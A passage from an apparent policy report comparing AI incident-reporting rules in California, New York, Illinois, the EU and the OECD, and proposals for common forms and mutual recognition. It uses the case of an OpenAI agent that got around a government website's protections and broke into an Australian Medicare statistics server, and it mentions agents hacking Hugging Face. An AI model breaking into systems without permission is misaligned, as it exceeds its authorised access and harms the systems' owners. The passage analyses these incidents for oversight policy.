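A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the wait. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the institute would have learned of the breach 26 days earlier, but still 66 days after it happened. Every deadline in the four laws starts when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it took place. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that watches them closely. (If OpenAI found the breach well before 12 August, a deadline would have saved more time.)

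Australian government systems had not detected the breach either. Faster monitoring by either side would have helped much more than a shorter deadline. Faster monitoring might also have mattered outside Australia, because OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, after the Medicare breach but before OpenAI had recorded that breach.

### Whom OpenAI would have had to tell

California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. No one died or was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The agent got around a government website's protections, but nothing made public suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The same would be true under the New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force.

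Even if the breach had counted as a reportable incident, the reports would have gone to US state officials. None of the state laws requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has broken into, except perhaps under the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. Australia would have had to wait for a state to inform the US federal government and for the federal government to pass the news on.

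The European rules might have required a report of the breach. It probably wouldn't meet the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, because the agent caused no serious disruption or harm. But the code of practice covers "serious" cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and requires a report within five days. If this breach was serious enough, the AI Office would have had a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia did. However, somebody would have to decide whether breaking into a statistics server without taking personal data is serious. It is also unclear whether the code would cover this agent, because the EU's duties apply to models that developers put on the European market, and OpenAI was using this one internally.

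The AI Office belongs to the same Network as the Australian institute, but no rule would have required the Office to pass on the warning. Britain had no reporting duty, and the White House accord did not yet exist.

No law required anyone to tell UK AISI, CAISI or any other institute either, and there is no public sign that anyone did before Albanese spoke. A report from Canberra could have led other institutes to check what agents do when a website refuses to give them data, just as the Mythos 5 incident seems to have shaped UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Such a report would not have exposed an unreleased model, since a tester needs to know only what the agent was trying to do and how it responded to the refusal.

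### Identical rules, a common form and mutual recognition

Governments can make their rules more consistent in three ways. They can set identical duties, though a developer may still have to report to each government separately. They can agree on a common form, so that every authority accepts the same set of facts even if their definitions and deadlines differ. Or they can adopt mutual recognition, so that a report to one authority counts as a report to the others.

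Suppose a developer has to deal with four authorities after an incident, and needs 40 hours to investigate, 10 hours to decide whether the incident counts under each definition, and 10 hours to fill in each form. With four different sets of rules and forms, the work takes 120 hours. Identical rules or a common form would each reduce it to 90 hours, and both together to 60. With mutual recognition, the work would also take 60 hours, even if the rules and forms stayed different.

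None of these would shorten the investigation, which is likely to be the largest part of the work in a case like the Medicare breach, so the savings on incident reports are modest. A developer would save much more if governments recognised each other's tests, because tests take weeks.

When Illinois accepts an incident report filed elsewhere, it learns the same facts as if the developer had written to Illinois directly. But an institute that accepts another institute's test instead of running its own gives up a second check on the model. Governments should therefore be quick to recognise incident reports and routine documents, and much slower to recognise red teaming.

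#### A common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, and countries are free to use it within their own laws. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The Medicare breach would count as at least a hazard, but the state laws have no general category for near misses.

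The three states already have something close to a common form. Each must set up a way to report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This is quick to fill in but leaves out things an institute would want to know:

- which version of the model was involved;
- how the developer discovered the incident;
- whether it has fixed the cause;
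- whom else it has told.

The EU code requires more, including the model involved, the people affected and the developer's response. A common form could add the missing items without any legislature changing its definition of an incident. New York could probably begin on its own, because the State Senate's bill allows the state office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after an incident.

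The form should also include a permanent number for the incident. All three states plan to publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting with California in 2027. If a developer reported the same incident to all three, readers might count it three times.

#### Recognition of federal rules

The American states' rules provide for one-way recognition of federal requirements, a first step towards mutual recognition. Each state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements, which counts as complying with the state's.

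California's clause covers only incident reporting, and it applies even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to send reports to the state. California could therefore save developers a filing but never learn of the incident. New York's clause also covers only incident reporting, but the bill requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. This takes developers almost no extra work, and other governments would do well to copy it.

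Illinois sets more conditions for accepting a federal rule. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the federal standard must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state's emergency agency must list the federal rules it accepts on its website. These conditions protect the stricter state law but make it less likely that any federal rule will qualify.

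All three clauses can also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, it violates state law if it breaks that document's requirements. The reporting duty that the task force announced in October would be a good candidate for designation. To qualify in New York or Illinois, it would need to be in writing and would probably need a deadline close to 72 hours.

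None of the three clauses allows a state to accept a report filed in Brussels or London, or even in another state. The AI Act lets foreign bodies certify some high-risk AI systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, but this doesn't cover incident reports or tests of frontier models. International recognition would therefore require new agreements or changes to the laws.

### What consistent rules would gain

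The American states show that governments can align their rules without negotiating a treaty. Illinois enacted its law less than ten months after California and used the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the provisions that California and New York already shared: safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk assessments, incident reporting and enforcement by the attorney general.

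As a result, a developer can write one framework for all three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. One small difference is that New York's bill asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and California's law does not. A developer can satisfy both by writing to New York's standard and sending the same document to California.

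Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. A company that operates in all three states has to have its report ready within 72 hours, so California will probably often get it early without changing its law.

Comparable records may be a larger benefit than saved work. If authorities record the same facts about each incident, an institute can see whether several companies' agents are starting to behave in the same way, which no single developer can see from its own records. Comparable records are also easy to arrange, because Illinois already requires large developers to publish machine-readable risk summaries. A developer that prepares such a file for Illinois could publish it for everyone, and institutes could keep test records in a compatible format under the Network's guidance.

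Making these laws match would probably do little to achieve the third gain people hope for, which is to stop developers from moving to the place with the weakest rules. Thurnherr expected common evaluation standards to help in this way. But New York's rules apply to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the EU's apply to models sold in Europe. A developer that moved its offices would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers there.

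In pre-release testing, a developer can choose which institutes to work with, and a cautious company might prefer the one that shares its findings least. Agreeing on what institutes do with a report would therefore do more to prevent developers from choosing on that basis than agreeing on deadlines.

### What consistent rules would cost

The same history shows how agreement can weaken a rule. The law New York passed in 2025 counted more kinds of near miss than the final version does. A model acting without a request from its user could qualify if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach would have been more likely to count under that definition. New York replaced it with California's narrower one but kept its own 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. Illinois then adopted the same definition and deadline as New York.

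Two of the three states chose the stricter deadline, and Illinois added audits that neither of the others required, so the states did not simply settle for the weakest rule. But the narrower definition probably matters more, because a shorter deadline is little use for incidents that developers do not have to report.

Sharing a definition also means that all three states fail to cover an agent that hacks a government website without hurting anyone. If each had written its own definition, one of them might have covered this case.

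Fixing the gap would also take longer now. From 2027, California officials must recommend yearly updates to several definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the requirement doesn't cover the definition of an incident. New York's first report with recommended changes is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. Each legislature would then have to pass any changes. An international agreement would probably take even longer to revise, while the abilities of AI agents can change considerably within a year.

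*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised a related worry before New York and Illinois had settled their versions. It argued that California had no systematic way to check whether developers complied and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

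Illinois answered part of this criticism eight months later, with its yearly audits. It could do so only because California's law was not a fixed national standard. This is a good reason to agree on minimum rules that any government may exceed, rather than fixed, identical rules. Developers would lose some of the savings that identical rules bring, but mostly where a government had decided that the minimum was too weak.

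Even a well-written report may not lead to action. LawAI points out that the Californian office receiving incident reports lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The penalties are also small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue that qualifies a developer as "large". New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeated violations.

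### A workable minimum

Britain's proposed G20 compact and the September 2026 joint statement both call for faster or wider sharing of incident reports. Neither would require countries to have identical laws. A common reporting form could include a category for any case in which a model gets into someone else's computer system without permission, even if nobody is hurt. This category would cover both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

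If developers had to report every failed break-in attempt, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Agents may try to get into restricted systems online very often, and OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. Requiring reports only for successful break-ins would reduce the volume. Developers could report a break-in within 72 hours if it did serious harm and include the rest in a monthly summary.

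Developers should warn the owner of the affected system first. New York and Illinois require each large developer to give the state three named contacts, but the state laws don't require any government to name a contact for developers. In Australia, OpenAI's warning sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox meant for the public. If each Network member published an address that its staff monitor around the clock, developers would at least know where to send such a warning, and the country's institute could learn of it the same day.

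Governments would also have to agree on who may forward a report. The simplest rule would let any authority tell every Network institute the model's name, the type of incident and whether the developer had fixed the cause, but not the technical details. California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws to send even this directly to a foreign institute, since their lists of permitted recipients include no one beyond the federal government. Until they do, CAISI, which has stopped publishing its own reports, would have to forward the information.
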